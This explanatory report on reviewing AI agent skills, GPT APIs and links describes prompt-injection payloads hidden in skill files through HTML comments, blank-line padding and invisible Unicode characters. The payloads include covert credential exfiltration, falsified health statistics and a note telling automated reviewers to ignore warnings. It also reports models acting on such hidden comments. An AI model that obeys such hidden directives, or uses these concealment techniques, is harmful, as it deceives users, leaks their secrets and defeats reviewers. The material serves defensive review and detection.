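The first check on a skill is to read the downloaded SKILL.md file as raw text. The file uses Markdown, a notation that GitHub, registry pages and editor previews convert into a formatted page. The formatted page leaves out HTML comments, but an agent that loads the file reads them in full.

VirusTotal found 28 malicious skills with the harmful instruction inside a comment. Half of these had usable documentation followed by a single comment on the last line that registered the agent with an outside hub. Another skill was a checklist for reviewing code security. Its visible text mentioned validating the environment, and the comment below contained a command to download a script from an outside server and run it.

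A more common trick needs no special notation. In 56 malicious skills, the creator put between 78 and 825 blank lines before the harmful instruction, so that a person scrolling through the file would think it had ended. One of these skills looked up World Health Organization statistics. After 733 blank lines, a final sentence directed the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure was. Some scanners would also miss this because they cut long files short. A reviewer should therefore always check the end of the file.

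In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on comments that people don't see. They took a harmless code-formatting skill and added a comment with instructions to list the computer's environment variables, read credential files and send data to an outside address. They then asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code. Both models asked for the code or its location when they had the original skill, but with the altered one, each proposed using at least one of the tools the comment called for.

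The researchers then added a safety instruction to treat skills as untrusted, refuse sensitive actions the user had not authorised, and report suspicious hidden text. Both models stopped proposing the tools and wrote that they would ignore the hidden instructions. The test used only one request and one skill, and it counted proposed actions rather than completed ones. It shows that comments can influence these models, but not how reliable the safety instruction would be against other comments or with other models.

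Wang and colleagues recommend either showing reviewers everything the model will read or removing hidden content before the model gets it. If all comments are removed, nobody has to judge whether each one is malicious. But removal protects users only if the agent loads the cleaned file. If the registry cleans its own copy and users still download the original, they install the comments too.

Few creators hide text. Including the six skills that used invisible characters, the total is 90, or 1.4% of the 6,637 malicious skills. In most of the others, a person reading the files could see the harmful instruction or code, though it might look routine. VirusTotal calls the 90 a lower bound because it counted a skill only when the passage its system had flagged was hidden. The share may also differ across whole registries, since the sample includes only skills that someone chose to submit.

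### Flagging invisible characters

A reviewer who reads the raw file in an ordinary editor can miss text written in characters that don't display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes several kinds of these. "Tag characters" mirror the letters, digits and punctuation on a keyboard but are usually invisible, and some models can read text written in them. Zero-width characters take up no space on the line, and creators have used them to encode messages and to break up words.

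The six skills that VirusTotal found had four different payloads, and some were only demonstrations. In one, a line that looked empty contained 182 tag characters, which spelled a directive with a placeholder where the harmful command would go. Another creator offered a tool for checking an agent's memory for this kind of hidden text. The tool's title, introduction and headings contained 888 zero-width characters, which encoded a directive to end every answer with a promotional line and to save that rule in the agent's memory.

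In a third skill, the harmful paragraph was readable. It directed the agent to send access keys to an outside address and not tell the user. The creator had added 79 zero-width spaces between the words, which a person would not see but which would keep a program searching for telltale phrases from finding a match.

A program can detect all of this by checking the character codes instead of the displayed text, but invisible characters are also common in innocent files. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a simple scanner that gives a high rating to any run of more than ten consecutive tag characters, or to more than 100 scattered through a file. Run length is a sensible test because the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales each contain six tag characters, whereas a written instruction needs dozens. In February 2026 the scanner found nothing clearly malicious in OpenClaw's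 registry or OpenAI's skills collection. Most of the hits were emoji, and some were test cases for security scanners.

Embrace The Red also tested the technique on a trusted skill by adding invisible text to a copy of a security skill from OpenAI's collection. Claude Code followed the added directive, with automatic approval of commands switched on. When Embrace The Red repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code detected the invisible text and refused. At about that time, however, Embrace The Red found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website. Reviewers therefore can't assume that the user's agent will catch hidden text they miss.

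VirusTotal recommends removing zero-width characters, decoding or rejecting tag characters, and collapsing long runs of blank lines before any further analysis. It makes sense to record what was removed. A few zero-width characters in an emoji are not suspicious, but 888 of them in a title and some headings are good evidence that the creator was hiding something.

### Having a model classify the directives

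Once all the text is visible, the reviewer has to determine what the agent would do if it followed the instructions. Keyword searches are poor at this, particularly for directives to conceal an action. VirusTotal gives no count of these directives because words such as "silently" also appear in legitimate skills, and simple rules could not reliably tell the two apart. A backup tool, for example, may run silently just to avoid interrupting the user.

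The same is true of directives to write to the agent's memory or configuration files. A legitimate skill might store the user's preferred date format there, but what a skill saves can keep influencing the agent after the user has removed the skill. In one case, a creator wrote a passage encouraging the agent to take breaks on a social site for agents without telling its user, and to save a reminder that it had unread replies. The passage contained no dangerous command that a keyword rule could match.

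Security companies therefore use language models to judge what the instructions mean. Google Cloud argues that defenders now have to analyse agent instructions and settings as well as code, and its own service for doing so runs on VirusTotal's Code Insight. A model can often distinguish a backup tool from a tool that steals credentials when a word list can't. However, the creator may have written some of the text to influence the model. The skill with the 888 hidden characters ended with a note to automated reviewers that it had passed an audit and that any warning was a false positive. A reviewing model should treat such a note as suspicious, since honest creators have little need to tell a scanner what to conclude.

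Long skills are also hard to check because a harmful sentence may sit among pages of ordinary documentation. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) try to solve this in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* by using a small model to choose a few passages and a stronger model to judge them.

### How the attention-based detector works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it assigns weights, called attention, to the tokens before it. A larger weight means that the earlier token has more influence at that point. The model has a series of layers, each with several "heads" that calculate their own weights.

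Etteib and colleagues start from the idea that a model can't follow an instruction without paying attention to it. Earlier detectors had used attention to find instructions in places where there should be only data, such as a web page. That doesn't work for skills, which consist of instructions from beginning to end. So the researchers use attention only to rank the passages, and leave the question of malice to the second model. The detector has five steps:

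1. A program splits the skill along its visible structure into headings, paragraphs, list items, code blocks, comments and so on.
2. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, reads the skill with a request to understand the operational instructions. The request says not to judge whether the skill is malicious.
3. The program records how much attention the tokens at the end of the prompt pay to each token of the skill. It uses the last four layers and all their heads.
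4. It turns these weights into a score for each passage and keeps the five highest-scoring passages.
5. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each of the five with a little surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a set threshold.

The score in step 4 comes from an average and a sum. If *L* is the set of layers, *H* the heads and *Q* the tokens at the end of the prompt, the score of token *i* is its average attention:

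A(i) = [sum of a(l, h, q, i) over all l in L, h in H and q in Q] / (|L| × |H| × |Q|)

Here a(l, h, q, i) is the attention from end token *q* to skill token *i* in layer *l* and head *h*. The score of a passage is the sum of A(i) over its tokens.

Because the score is a sum, long passages tend to score higher. Suppose a paragraph has 60 tokens with an average score of 0.002, and a comment has 20 tokens with an average of 0.004. The paragraph scores 0.12 and the comment 0.08, although the comment's tokens draw twice as much attention on average. The comment can still reach the judge if no more than four passages score higher.

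### Results in the laboratory

The researchers first tested the detector on 141 skills, after inserting a harmful instruction into 21 of them. The detector ranked the inserted passage first in only 19% of the malicious skills, in the top five in 86%, and in the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords ranked it first in 48% and in the top five in 86%, but did no better for the top ten because this method can't rank a passage that has no keywords.

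Using five passages per skill, the full detector caught 11 of the 21 malicious skills (52.4%) and raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless ones. The ranking had put the inserted passage in the top five for 18 skills, so in at least seven of the ten misses the larger model had classified the harmful passage as harmless. The same model caught ten skills when it judged every passage, so in this test the ranking greatly reduced the number of passages to judge without reducing the number of skills caught. The researchers had chosen a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, which partly explains the low recall.

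### Results on public registries

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh. For comparison, they had the larger model read each skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both methods had flagged, and confirmed 131 as malicious. In 49 of these, the creator made the purpose obvious, for instance in the name. The other 82 were disguised as harmless. One, for example, was presented as a secure backup tool but uploaded the user's private keys.

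| Type of malicious skill | Number | Caught by attention-based detector | Caught by full reading | Caught only by attention-based detector | Caught only by full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) | 5 | 8 |
| Hidden behind a benign cover | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) | 45 | 14 |
| All | 131 | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) | 50 | 22 |

The attention-based detector's advantage over full reading comes almost entirely from the hidden skills. Of those that stole credentials, it caught 89%, while full reading caught 37%. The researchers attribute the gap to pages of harmless documentation, which dilute the warning signs when a model reads everything at once. The detector presents the harmful passage nearly on its own.

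The 131 skills include only those that at least one of these two methods flagged, so the percentages are not recall in the usual sense. They leave out any malicious skill that both methods missed. Both methods also relied on the same model for the final judgement, so they may well have missed some of the same skills. The laboratory figure of 52.4% is a useful warning because the researchers in that test knew where all the harmful instructions were.

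It is also unclear how much of the success is due to attention. On a smaller sample of 65 malicious skills, most of them obvious, the researchers compared the three highest-ranked passages with three chosen at random. Checking the ranked passages caught 96.9% of the skills, but checking the random ones still caught 83.1%. The small model's attention also only approximates that of the agent that will load the skill, and that agent usually runs on a much larger model.

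### Misses and false alarms

In 13 of the 22 malicious skills that the attention-based detector missed and full reading caught, the creator had put an encoded installation command on a single line, and the program that splits the skill into passages had not separated the command from the surrounding text. The small model therefore never ranked the command separately.

Etteib and colleagues suggest a second pass in which the larger model reads the flagged skills in full, but this can't catch skills that the first pass missed. A registry would do better to run both methods on every skill, which would still be cheap. The researchers estimate that scanning all 134,934 skills would cost $34 with the attention-based detector and $76 with full reading.

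The larger burden is people's time. Of the 359 reviewed skills, 27 were false alarms. Several of these warned users about malware, and others contained fake credentials for testing security scanners. By the study's counts, the attention-based detector flagged 23 of the 27 and full reading flagged seven, including three flagged by both. That gives a precision of about 83% (109 of 132) for the attention-based detector and about 92% (81 of 88) for full reading.

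Both figures leave out the hardest cases. Another 80 of the flagged skills were tools for security research or simulated attacks, which the researchers counted separately because they don't attack their own users. The two reviewers, who each had several years of experience in computer security, could not determine whether 121 skills, a third of all those they reviewed, were malicious. A registry that used the detector would have to decide what to do about each of these skills.

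### Comparing the instructions with the stated purpose

Some harmful instructions look suspicious only to someone who knows what the agent is supposed to do. The sentence about malaria in Nigeria mentions no password, command or outside address. It would be harmless in a skill for generating dummy data, but in a skill for looking up health statistics it makes the agent give false answers. A reviewer who hasn't kept the skill's description in mind could easily mistake it for a formatting rule.

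The last check is therefore to ask whether the advertised task requires each action in the instructions. It helps to note what data the agent would use and where it would send that data. Etteib and colleagues describe a skill that offered to prepare software projects for release. It collected all files likely to contain a password or key, then uploaded them to what the creator called shared team storage, without asking for confirmation. A release tool might need some configuration files, but it doesn't need to collect all the project's secrets.

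Another of their examples was a stock analysis tool that sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. The attacker could then read the user's queries and alter the answers. The attack needed only one line of settings, with no harmful command and no access to the user's files. That line is hard to recognise as an attack from the code alone, but nothing in the tool's description explains why a stock lookup should pass through an unknown party's server.

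This check is more demanding than the consistency score that Hou and colleagues calculated, which mostly found careless descriptions. A vague listing is usually a minor fault, but the creator should explain any action the task doesn't need. A language model can list the actions and suggest which don't fit, and a person can then ask the creator about those.

The comparison can't settle every case. The 80 security tools may match their descriptions exactly, and whether to allow them is a policy question. The harmful text may also be outside the file under review, in a second skill that the first directs the agent to install. Etteib and colleagues judged each skill separately and acknowledge that they could miss such chains. The reviewer has to read the second skill too and treat its instructions as part of the first.

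## Checking the external APIs an agent calls

A reviewer can download a second skill and read it, but the content behind an external API stays on the API operator's server. The operator can change the API's answers without changing the agent, so the platform has no update to review. Users still see those answers on the page of an agent that passed review. Wei and Xue quote a 2024 OpenAI help page that told users to use only APIs from providers they trusted.

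Shen and colleagues describe a GPT whose creator used an external API to connect it to a Japanese company that sells adult videos on a website open only to visitors in Japan. The GPT displayed the material inside ChatGPT, bypassing both the website's regional limit and OpenAI's rules. The researchers had already found this GPT through its listing, so a reviewer could have caught it without looking at the API. If the listing had been innocent, the API settings and a test conversation would have been the main evidence.

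### Why having an API is a poor warning sign

Shen and colleagues screened GPT listings for misuse and found that 4.39% of the misused GPTs (90 of 2,051) had an external API, compared with 2.58% of other GPTs (18,489). If a reviewer flagged every GPT with an API, about 0.5% of the flags would be correct, and the reviewer would still miss 1,961 misused GPTs. The true precision could be higher, because some of the 18,489 may be disguised misused GPTs that the listing screen missed, but nobody has measured it.

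Calling an API is even less unusual among popular GPTs. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 GPTs with the most conversations and found that 91 (18%) used at least one outside service.

Most of these services have ordinary purposes. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), Wu, Jaff and colleagues studied 4,592 external APIs in GPTs they collected in May 2024. The most widely used third-party API let GPTs browse the web, and others offered weather data, product searches and web hosting.

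### Whether APIs help misused GPTs answer

Shen and colleagues also tested whether misused GPTs did what their listings described. They ran the opening questions for 1,314 of these GPTs and recorded 4,579 conversations. They used language models to judge whether each reply answered the question and to rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5.

In the study's headline result, external APIs raised the answer rate on illegal activity by 22.81 percentage points (reported as 22.81%), from 77.19% in conversations without tools to 100.00% in those that used only external APIs. The table shows all four scenarios for which the researchers report rates for external APIs alone.

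| Scenario | Answered, no tools | Answered, external API only | Harm score, no tools | Harm score, external API only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.19% | 100.00% | 3.32 | 3.07 |
| Economic harm | 77.02% | 64.29% | 4.08 | 4.33 |
| Fraud | 58.75% | 66.67% | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Pornography | 77.54% | 100.00% | 3.27 | 4.85 |

Only 49 conversations across all scenarios, from 22 GPTs, used external APIs alone, and Shen and colleagues do not report how many of these concerned illegal activity. If ten did, and the API made no difference, there would still be about a 7.5% chance that all ten got an answer. Even that calculation treats the conversations as independent, although several must have come from the same GPT. The answers on illegal activity were also slightly less harmful with an API than without one.

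The answer rate for economic harm was lower with an API. The researchers read the conversations and found that failed connections were the main cause of the weaker results for economic harm and fraud. In one case, the service returned only an error message. Both the answer rate and the harm score rose clearly only for pornography, and the Japanese case shows how an API could cause this. But most misuse needs no API, since about 80% of the tested GPTs held at least one conversation without using any tool.

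### What a scan of the address can show

Shen and colleagues used VirusTotal to check the API addresses of all 90 misused GPTs, along with 500 chosen at random from the other GPTs. It found nothing malicious in either group. The addresses checked presumably included the one that supplied the adult videos, so VirusTotal did not identify at least one API that helped a GPT break the rules as malicious.

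This isn't surprising, because a reputation scan looks for signs that a domain is involved in things like phishing or malware. A company that sells adult videos may pass it. The scan also doesn't send the request that the agent would send. Many APIs need particular inputs before they return anything, and the researchers decided that setting each one up by hand was too much work. A bad result would be a good reason to block an API, but reviewers can learn very little from a clean one about what the API returns. Reputation scans are more useful for links that users open themselves.

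### Comparing the requested fields with the purpose

An API's settings list the information it asks for, usually with a short description of each field. A reviewer can compare these fields with the agent's advertised task. Wei and Xue give the example of an astrology GPT that asks for a birthday and an email address, though it needs only the birthday to work.

Many APIs request information that could be sensitive. Of the 1,568 GPTs with external services that Wei and Xue analysed, 738 (47%) collected conversational information, such as the user's question. This can be legitimate, since a search service needs a query to work. The danger is that people type private things into their questions, and the service receives those too.

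In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) classified 44,102 fields from 5,286 GPTs and counted about 35% as personal or sensitive. Two thirds of those were conversation text, web addresses or the user's language, though a language setting is not very sensitive. Passwords made up 1.8% of all fields, email addresses 1.5% and medical history 0.2%. These are shares of fields, so they don't measure what share of GPTs collected each kind of data.

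OpenAI prohibited GPTs from collecting passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an account), so a field requesting either broke the rules whatever the GPT was for. Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of GPTs with external APIs requested security credentials. API keys were the most common (6.1%), and 0.7% of the GPTs asked for passwords. One task manager asked for a username and password and told the user that it needed them for OAuth, a standard way to connect accounts that normally makes handing over a password unnecessary.

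Wei and Xue tested whether a language model could do the comparison automatically. They gave Llama 3 8B the instructions of 1,293 GPTs along with the data that each one collected, and asked which data the task required. It flagged 18 GPTs. The researchers then made each of these call its API and confirmed eight cases of unnecessary collection. The model had been wrong about four, another four had servers that did not respond, and one required the user to sign up. (The published breakdown leaves one GPT unaccounted for.)

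The model was therefore right in eight of the twelve cases the researchers could settle. They do not report checking the GPTs it passed, so its recall is unknown. Most of the confirmed cases were fairly minor. Six GPTs collected an email address they didn't need, often to follow up on feedback, and in three of these the field was optional. The most worrying case was a CV builder that asked for a "desired" password, although its server generated its own. Users might well have entered a password they used elsewhere.

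### Finding out who runs the server

A reviewer next needs to establish who receives the data. Wu and colleagues compared each API's domain with that of the GPT that used it, and counted the 82.9% of APIs whose domains didn't match as third-party services. A mismatch is therefore normal and isn't a sign of deception, but it does mean the creator may have little control over what the server does, and may not know what it does.

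The address in an agent's settings sometimes belongs to a service that passes requests on to others. Services such as Zapier connect an agent to thousands of other services, and Carrillo and colleagues warn that a single call can trigger several more. The reviewer then has to ask the creator which of these services the agent uses. If the creator can't answer, the platform has approved a connection without knowing which services it reaches.

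Reviewers also need to check all of an agent's APIs together, because they share the same conversation. Wu and colleagues tried a recipe GPT with two APIs. The recipe service received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising service received the entire question, including health information it did not need. A reviewer who checked only the recipe service would have found nothing wrong. About 9% of the GPTs with APIs had more than one.

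Another advertising API, which appeared in 3.50% of GPTs with APIs, received the GPT's name and description along with keywords from the conversation. Because so many GPTs used it, its operator could have tracked people from one GPT to another, though Wu and colleagues did not show that this happened. They also note that OpenAI had by then lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs, so having an advertising API did not in itself break the rules.

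### Reading the privacy policy

Yan and colleagues explain that users could open "Privacy settings" in a GPT's menu to see the outside domains it connected to and the required links to their privacy policies. But some links did not lead to a policy. The 500 popular GPTs connected to 109 domains, and the researchers could open the policies of 92. Nine links were broken, including one that still had a placeholder address, and five led only to the service's homepage.

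Wu and colleagues tried to download the policy for each API in their study and got a result for 94% of them, but it was often useless. Among the policies that appeared at least four times, which they examined closely, about a third belonged to another service, such as Google or GitHub, and 27.0% were empty. Another 5.3% were OpenAI's own policy, and 3.8% contained only a tracking pixel, a tiny image that records visits.

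They then used a language model to compare each policy with the data that the API requested. The model classified only 5.8% of the APIs as having a policy consistent with everything they collected. This number is probably much too low. When two people checked the model's work on 625 data items, it had a recall of 98.77% and a precision of 86.57% at spotting inconsistencies. Most of the items really were inconsistent, so the model could score this well even if it often misjudged the properly disclosed ones. Together with the published accuracy of 87.44%, these figures imply that about 150 items were properly disclosed and that the model wrongly flagged about 73 of them.

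An API counted as consistent only if every item it collected passed, and half of the APIs collected five or more items. If the model wrongly flags nearly half of properly disclosed items, an API with five items and a perfect policy would pass only about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes the errors are independent, but a third of them involved user queries, which the model failed to recognise in phrases such as "all user input". The study is still good evidence that many policies omit items, but not that 94% of them do.

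Carrillo and colleagues used a different method and found that 15% of GPTs had complete disclosure. Disclosure was partial for 42.7% and "broken" for 37.9%, meaning that the policy was missing, was unreachable or did not mention the data. They left out the remaining GPTs because their policies were not in English. Of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure, 753 sent no personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. By the study's counts, about 3,900 GPTs requested at least one kind of personal data, and only 39 of them, or 1%, disclosed all of it. However, "partial" includes policies that cover the data in general terms, which may be vague without being misleading.

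Missing policies matter more when the data is medical. Wu and colleagues describe a pneumonia GPT that sent users' X-rays to an outside server whose privacy policy the researchers could not open. For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026 and found 170 with external APIs. Only 73 of the 170 had a policy they could open, and seven linked to an unrelated one. Of the other 97, 62 listed no domain, and the rest had problems such as broken links or services that had closed down.

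The researchers then had a language model score 38 policies, and nearly 70% fell below their cut-off for an adequate policy. Common faults were saying nothing about data sharing, cookies or users' rights. Human reviewers largely agreed with the scores. But a high score doesn't prove that the service follows its policy, because the scores measure only the quality of the policy itself.

| Study | Sample | Policy that researchers could read | Quality of disclosure |
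|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 109 domains used by the 500 most popular GPTs | 84% of domains | Not assessed |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,592 APIs | 94% of APIs, including empty policies | 5.8% of APIs fully consistent, probably an underestimate |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 5,286 GPTs | 64% of GPTs | 15% of GPTs complete, mostly with no personal data to disclose |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 170 medical GPTs | 43% of GPTs | About 30% of 38 policies adequate |

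The table shows that poor policies are very common, so a poor policy is weak evidence against any particular creator. Because the studies count different things, the table doesn't show that policies have worsened over time.

### Careless creators and deceptive ones

Many of these faults look like carelessness. Wu and colleagues found that 1.93% of GPTs with APIs included one called "OpenAI Profile", which had been an example on OpenAI's page for making GPTs. Others still had the sample weather service or a sample pet shop. These APIs did nothing useful for the GPTs, and the researchers think many creators added them by accident. Creators who leave sample APIs in a finished GPT probably haven't thought hard about the privacy policy either.

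Other creators misunderstood how the system works. Carrillo and colleagues found one who asked for the user's original request and added a note that names and other sensitive details should be replaced with asterisks. The creator seems to have believed that ChatGPT would make these replacements before sending the text. Many others relied on automatic policy generators, which produce general statements that may not fit the API.

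Carrillo and colleagues also suggest that some creators may deliberately obscure what they collect, but they can't tell which ones from their data. None of these studies established a creator's intent. An amateur might easily leave a broken link or borrow a policy, so a reviewer should ask for a correction before assuming anything worse. A sensitive field with no plausible use, or a policy that denies collecting what the API plainly requests, is stronger evidence of intent. In one example from Wu and colleagues, an API asked for the user's fitness level while its policy said that the company did not collect personal information. Even in that case, someone may have copied the policy without reading it.

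The platform can block the API until the creator removes the field, without first determining intent, because a password sent to a careless creator's server is also at risk. The creator's response may then help reveal intent, since an honest creator has little reason to keep asking for data that the agent doesn't need.

### Making live test calls

Settings and policies describe what an API should do, so the last check is to use the agent and record what it sends and receives. To see what agents send, Carrillo and colleagues rebuilt three API connections from their dataset and pointed them at their own servers, which displayed whatever arrived.

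- **Weather:** The server received the location exactly as the user had typed it. ChatGPT did not add a location from the user's internet address, and when the user gave no location, it sent none.
- **Conversation text:** This was the API with the note about asterisks. The server received the user's full message, with nothing removed.
- **CV builder:** ChatGPT tried to fill in every field with details from the user's message, and left the others empty.

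In these tests, the data that left the platform depended on the fields the creator had defined and on what the user typed. This suggests that the list of fields gives reviewers a good guide to what an API can receive. Even an optional field can expose a detail the user hadn't decided to share, because the model may fill it in. But three tests can't rule out other behaviour, and the researchers say that APIs with a different login method might receive more.

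They recommend that platforms let users see and edit outgoing data before it is sent. They also suggest an automatic check that discourages creators from defining very broad fields. One example would be a field for the whole conversation. Carrillo and colleagues found that 1,831 GPTs captured entire conversations, and only 0.5% of these had policies that disclosed this.

Reviewers need to test the receiving side of an API call with the real server. They can't rely on the suggested opening questions to trigger the call. When Shen and colleagues ran those questions, at most 25 of the 90 misused GPTs with external APIs called one, although some of the 90 had no opening questions to run. It is better to write at least one request for each function in the API's settings and confirm from the raw messages that the call took place. A skill can also contact addresses missing from its documentation,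 which leaves reviewers without a list of functions to work from.

Reviewers should not count a failed call as a pass. Four of the 18 GPTs that Wei and Xue followed up had servers that did not respond, so the researchers could not tell what those APIs did. It makes sense to keep the API switched off until a call succeeds. Even then, the reviewer knows only what the server returned to those requests on that day.

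## Tracing links that take users off the platform

Unlike an external API, which brings outside content into the conversation, a link takes the user to a page the platform does not control. That page may ask for a password or a payment, or offer a file to download. Reviewers can find most links fairly easily, but judging the sites they lead to is harder.

### Where links appear

A creator can put a link in a GPT's description, the creator profile or the GPT's answers. A link in an answer may come from the instructions, a knowledge file, an API or a web search, so a reviewer may not see it until the GPT produces it.

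The profile link is especially important because it appears beside the creator's name on every GPT they publish. OpenAI accepts only a verified domain there, and each creator can link only one. Creators verify a domain by adding a record to its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.

Domain verification stops a creator from presenting a bank's website as their own, but a phisher can pass it with a domain they bought, because it checks only ownership. OpenAI also uses domain verification to let people with a matching email address join an organisation's workspace, where it again checks ownership.

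Verification is more useful once someone discovers that a site is malicious, because the creator can't easily claim that it belongs to somebody else. But Hou and colleagues note that an attacker may have broken into an honest creator's site.

### A scan of 26,275 domains

Shen and colleagues used links to look for GPTs whose listings hid their purpose. A creator can write a harmless description, but a phishing scheme still needs a phishing site. The scan had four steps:

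1. The researchers extracted every domain from the public data on the GPTs they had collected. This gave 26,275 domains, of which 298 were associated with GPTs they had already identified as misused.
2. A program visited each domain and recorded 557 destinations to which sites forwarded it.
3. The researchers looked up the domains and the redirect destinations in VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors, and in Google Safe Browsing, Google's list of unsafe sites.
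4. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's vendors called it malicious.

The study found 50 malicious domains, which 50 creators had linked to from 446 GPTs. Security vendors labelled 33 as phishing, 28 as malware and two as spam, with some domains receiving more than one label. Google Safe Browsing recognised only three, all of which VirusTotal had also flagged, so a platform that relied on Google's list alone would have missed the other 47.

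The labels are a rough guide to what each site did. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) found that vendors often disagree about whether an address is used for phishing or malware. The majority label was correct only 81.72% of the time.

Only three of the 50 creators linked a domain that VirusTotal rated benign but that redirected visitors to a malicious one. Checking the listed domain was enough to identify the other 47. Most redirects are also harmless, since three malicious destinations would be only about 0.5% of the 557 recorded. A business may redirect visitors because it has moved its website.

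Three is probably a minimum, because the researchers visited the sites with Requests, a Python library that follows redirects sent by a server but doesn't run the scripts on a page. It would miss a redirect that a script triggers in a user's browser.

### The trading scheme and the 80 assistants

In the clearest case of redirection, one creator published 21 GPTs promoting the same trading platform. The descriptions mentioned free registration, a bonus and "high-profit potential", and the creator added upward arrows to direct users to the linked domain. VirusTotal classified that domain as benign, but it redirected users to a suspected phishing site.

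A reviewer could have caught this creator without following the link. Shen and colleagues had already used the listings to identify several of the GPTs as misused. The redirect hid the destination from a reputation check, but the creator still needed sales talk to get people to click.

In the other published case, the problem was much harder to spot from the listings. One creator made 80 GPTs for different jobs, with titles such as "Professional Coder" and "Logo Creator". Each listing had a link to a suspected malware site beside the creator's name. Users had 139,435 interactions with the GPTs connected to this site.

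That number measures use of the GPTs, not visits to the site, and nobody has published how many users clicked. The GPTs may also have worked as described. The two creators account for 101 of the 446 GPTs, while 25 of the 50 creators had only one. The number of creators is therefore a better measure of how common malicious links were than the number of GPTs.

### Whether a bad link means a bad agent

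Shen and colleagues argue that a GPT linked to a phishing domain is most likely designed for phishing. Hou and colleagues, however, concluded that a domain's reputation alone doesn't reliably predict whether an agent is safe. They extracted 7,623 domains that creators used as display names, almost all from the GPT Store. VirusTotal's vendors had marked 677 of them as malicious or suspicious, while Google Safe Browsing marked none. The creators who used those 677 domains had published 4,264 agents, but the researchers detected malicious intent in only 106 (2.49%).

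The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues counted a domain as malicious after a single flag, so many of the 677 sites were probably harmless. They also looked for malicious intent mainly in the agents' instructions, which can be harmless even when the website is not.

The researchers also had instructions for only 3.46% of the GPTs they collected. If the 4,264 agents were typical, they had instructions for only about 150 of them. The 2.49% figure is therefore probably too low, but the study doesn't show by how much.

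A platform can block a dangerous link without determining what the creator intended, just as it can block an API that collects passwords. The creator may not know that someone has compromised the linked site.

### How many vendors should agree

The four-vendor rule is a compromise between false alarms and missed sites. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, checked 439 domains belonging to creators who had listed their GPTs in a third-party catalogue. Their results show how much the choice of threshold matters:

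| Vendors required | Domains flagged | Share of the 439 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 89 | 20.3% |
| At least 2 | 8 | 1.8% |
| At least 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| At least 4 | 1 | 0.2% |

The first row includes domains that a vendor labeled only "suspicious", while the other rows count only those labeled "malicious". The larger scan found a rate close to the last row's, also about 0.2% (50 malicious domains out of 26,275).

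A very low threshold flags many legitimate sites. *DomainHarvester* (2024) reports that VirusTotal's vendors flagged 558 of the 10,000 most popular domains at a low threshold. Creators could reasonably complain if a platform blocked their links on such weak evidence.

A high threshold can let real phishing through. In the sample of 439, three vendors flagged a domain whose address included the name of a large bank. It would have passed under the four-vendor rule, although a reviewer would surely want to know who ran the site. Zhao and colleagues did not investigate it further, so it may have been legitimate.

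In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the vendors on phishing pages they had built themselves. They copied a PayPal login page and one from the IRS, the US tax authority, 18 times each, and set the copies to discard anything a visitor typed. Only 15 of the 68 vendors detected any of the 36 sites in the first two weeks, and the best detected 26.

More than ten vendors caught the PayPal copies in the first scan, but none caught the IRS copies through VirusTotal alone. The four-vendor rule would therefore have caught only the PayPal copies. Peng and colleagues chose the IRS because phishers imitated it less often. A scam with an invented brand, like the trading platform, might be even harder to recognise because there is no original to compare it with.

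Four flags also may not come from four independent assessments. Three vendors flagged exactly the same 26 sites, and another three flagged the same 15, so some may have copied each other's lists. Choo and colleagues found similar overlaps in two years of VirusTotal reports, especially for phishing. They argue against any fixed threshold, because vendors specialise in different threats and some consistently detect the same addresses later than others.

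A platform could use two thresholds instead of one. A single flag would send the site to a human reviewer, and four flags would block the link until the creator explained it. If one-flag domains were as common as in the study by Hou and colleagues, reviewers would have to check about 2,300 of the 26,275 domains. That is a lot of work for a research team, but a platform could check the domains gradually as creators added them.

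### Why a clean result can be wrong

A site may have no flags because it is new. Choo and colleagues found that the best vendors became most accurate about five days after an address first appeared on VirusTotal. *MANTIS* (2025) reports that VirusTotal took more than eight days on average to detect newly registered malicious domains. Blocklists can be much slower. According to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), one public list added phishing domains a median of 64.4 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had listed them.

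A VirusTotal result can also be out of date. When Peng and colleagues tested the service, it retrieved vendors' findings only after someone submitted the same address again. The researchers submitted two more phishing sites just once, and four weeks later VirusTotal showed no malicious labels for either, although one was a copy of PayPal. VirusTotal may have changed since 2019, but reviewers can easily guard against this by scanning each address twice.

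The age of a domain can help reviewers decide which sites to rescan. *MANTIS* reports that 75.8% of the domains it predicted to be malicious had been registered within the past month. But many legitimate creators also have new domains. Zhao and colleagues found a spike in registrations in November 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTs, so rejecting every new domain would block people who are just starting a business.

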